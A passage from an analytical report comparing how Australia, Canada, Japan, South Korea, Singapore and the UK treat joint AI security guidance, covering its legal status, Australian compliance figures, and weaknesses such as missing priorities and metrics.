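A buyer should ask which edition of the manual an assessor used. Cybernion notes that the PSPF requires reassessments of cloud services to use the latest edition. A service that passed in August 2026 was not checked against the controls on agents that ASD added in September.

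### Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The other four countries rely more on recommendations, at least in their texts on AI security.

Canada publishes profiles of security controls that federal organisations can adapt. One of these, the Government of Canada's *Cyber security and privacy risk management* (2026), "suggests" controls to protect assets of medium value from non-state attackers. Its official summary doesn't mention AI. A department's security authorities can use the profile as a reference for their own, so it becomes an internal rule only when they adopt it. Canada has a binding directive on federal departments' automated decisions, but it mainly covers whether the decisions are fair and open to challenge.

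In Japan, the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune describes the national cyber office as "endorsing" the supply chain guidance, and reads this as a sign that AI security now calls for coordinated standards and oversight. The endorsement doesn't create that oversight in Japan. The government's own AI guidelines for business include security among their principles, but they are voluntary too. Japanese companies will probably first meet the joint advice in contracts, for example in the clauses on data use and audits that the law firm highlights.

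South Korea has at least two national texts, the 2023 guidelines and the AI security guidebook that the National Intelligence Service (NIS) distributed in December 2025. When the NIS announced the supply chain guidance three months later, it presented both as parts of the same effort, according to Asia Business Daily. The NIS reviews the security of IT systems that public bodies plan to introduce, so it has more influence over a ministry than over a private company.

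The second Korean text is a threat response manual from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which hasn't signed any of the joint publications. *Internet and Security Agency issued AI security threat response manual* (2026), from Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, dates the manual to 7 July and says it focuses on threats to large language models. The database files it under "cybersecurity regulation", a label that is easy to misread because an official manual need not impose penalties.

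Singapore's position is the clearest of the four. Its Cyber Security Agency says its guidelines on securing AI systems "are not mandatory" but strongly encourages system owners to consider them (CSA, 2024). The Companion Guide, a set of practical measures to choose from that the agency developed with AI and security practitioners, is also voluntary, so a company can't legally breach either document. In October 2025 the agency published a draft addendum on AI agents for public comment, before the Five Eyes agencies published their own advice on the subject.

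### Standards, regulators and courts

Britain shows how advice can become a technical standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary, and the government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the 2023 guidelines and *Deploying* among its references. The European standards body ETSI then based a technical specification on the code. Standards are usually voluntary too, but a museum can ask a supplier to meet a numbered standard in one line of a contract. It would be much harder to write a contract around a joint text from which readers are meant to take what suits them.

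Regulators could also use the joint texts without turning them into rules. If an intruder stole the museum's pictures of visitors' bags through an account that still had its factory password, a privacy regulator might ask what a careful organisation would have done. Published advice from the country's own cyber agency would be convenient evidence. The museum could reply that the agencies themselves said not all of the advice applies to every organisation. That defence might work for skipping an expensive measure such as a hardware security module, but it is unlikely to work for failing to change a password.

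The lawyers Ellis, Tay and Herrman expect official advice and business practice to move closer together. In *AI Data Security in the Spotlight*, they cite the advisory document *AI Data Security* and changes to Meta's internal governance as signs of this. One document and one company are weak evidence for a general trend, but the lawyers' recommendation to include risks such as data poisoning in an organisation's existing risk framework is sensible.

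### What the Australian figures measure

Australia checks every year how well its government follows general security rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) is based mainly on a survey of federal bodies. The directorate designed the survey, and 180 bodies, 94% of those asked, reported on themselves.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
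| Reached Level 2 on all of the Essential Eight | 15% | 22% |
| Assessed supply chain risks for applications, equipment and services | 74% | 70% |
| Trained privileged users at least once a year | 51% | 45% |
| Had an incident response plan | 86% | 90% |

The Essential Eight are basic security measures such as patching, backups and multifactor authentication. ASD defines maturity levels from 0 to 3 for each, and a body's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of the eight. Level 2 has been mandatory for non-corporate entities since July 2022. Three years later, about a fifth of the bodies surveyed had reached it. But 79 of those surveyed weren't required to, so the figure doesn't show exactly how many broke the rule.

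A second report, IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, is much more positive. In it, 92% of 100 non-corporate entities rated their overall compliance with the PSPF as effective, and none rated it as low. For technology alone, the share was 79% (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The two reports use different methods and cover different bodies, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The PSPF also covers buildings and staff, so a department can do well overall with weak cyber security.

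According to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25*, each entity assesses itself once a year and reports its ratings to its minister and to the department. Reporting poor results may embarrass an entity, but that also gives it a reason to rate itself generously.

None of these figures measures compliance with the joint texts, such as how many bodies keep an inventory of their AI systems, test their models or restrict their agents. They cover the year to June 2025, before ASD added most of its current AI controls. Essential Eight ratings don't measure compliance either, because the Essential Eight don't include the AI controls in the manual's software chapter. A department could reach the highest level while running an agent that has access to everything. The McKinsey survey didn't measure how many companies restrict their agents.

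Even so, probably few organisations have voluntarily adopted the hundred or more practices in the guidance on agents, since most bodies haven't fully adopted eight familiar measures, some of them under a mandatory rule. ASD also hears about only some of the incidents that would show the effect: 35% of the bodies said they reported at least half of their incidents to it.

ASD's next report to parliament is due by the end of 2026. It would be a good opportunity to ask about AI, starting with whether each body has the register of agents that the manual now recommends.

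### Too many measures, too little to measure

A fair criticism of the joint texts is that they contain long lists and few priorities. *Deploying* partly addresses this by ending with eight "particularly important measures", including strict access controls and protection of the weights. But one of the eight, "harden and update the IT deployment environment", could take a small IT department a year. In the same passage, the NSA and its partners also call comprehensive protection against all relevant attacks necessary, which makes it hard to postpone anything.

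A short list of priorities for each of four or five common situations would help most readers more than another general document. A single ranking wouldn't suit everyone, because priorities depend on the organisation. A laboratory with a valuable model should protect its weights first, while a museum that uses a supplier's chatbot should worry more about what its staff type in.

Much of the advice also repeats what organisations should already be doing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* notes that the ten groups of practices in *AI Data Security* aren't specific to AI. A company with good general security can therefore apply its existing encryption and access rules to the training data. A company without them has to start with the basics. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that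 Australia's government gave its own departments similar advice in 2026, though it was worried about attackers who use AI.

The lack of metrics is a more serious weakness. The joint texts have no levels like those of the Essential Eight, so two organisations can both claim to follow *Deploying* while doing very different things. Some of Australia's controls are easier to check. For example, an assessor can see whether an agent register exists and whether it lists each agent's owner, tools and permissions. Other controls require judgement, such as the one that limits agents to the "minimum set" of tools for their purpose.

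Fixed scores are also hard to compare over time, because the list of controls keeps changing. The share of bodies at Level 2 of the Essential Eight fell from 25% to 15%, mainly because ASD made the requirements harder in November 2023. ASD also added AI controls in each of the five editions of its manual from September 2025 to September 2026. An annual AI score would therefore measure bodies against a different list each year. ASD could avoid this by tracking a few measures that stay the same, such as the share of agents with their own identity.

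### Suppliers, small firms and borders

Another objection is that buyers depend on what suppliers choose to disclose. The museum may ask for the threat model that *Deploying* tells it to require and receive only marketing material. Similarly, the agencies ask organisations to examine the list of a model's data sources only "when available". The agencies' best reply is that they also ask developers to make products secure by default, which protects customers who can't negotiate. But that request is also voluntary, and it works best when a government or another big customer makes it a condition of purchase.

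Small firms get the least from the long technical texts. Most of these firms only use AI run by others, so *Deploying* isn't meant for them. The short Australian and New Zealand guide for small businesses is a better template than a simplified *Deploying* would be, because it can concentrate on what a small firm controls.

Voluntary advice has the advantage of speed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had controls on agents' identities and permissions in its manual four months after the joint guidance came out, while a new law would probably have taken years. ASD could also correct earlier advice. In the September edition of the manual's software chapter, it warns that validation and sanitisation, which *Deploying* recommends, "cannot be relied upon" to eliminate indirect injection, and tells developers to treat retrieved content as untrusted even after filtering it.

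The agencies can also argue that a joint text gives suppliers the same advice in several countries. A company that sells the bag scanner in Australia, Japan and South Korea can build it around the supply chain guidance, which agencies in all three countries signed. It may still need three sets of paperwork, because each country has its own process for making the advice a condition of sale. For AI agents, there is no common text, since no Asian agency signed the May 2026 guidance. Singapore's draft and Australia's new controls could easily diverge, and suppliers would then have to work out which differences matter.
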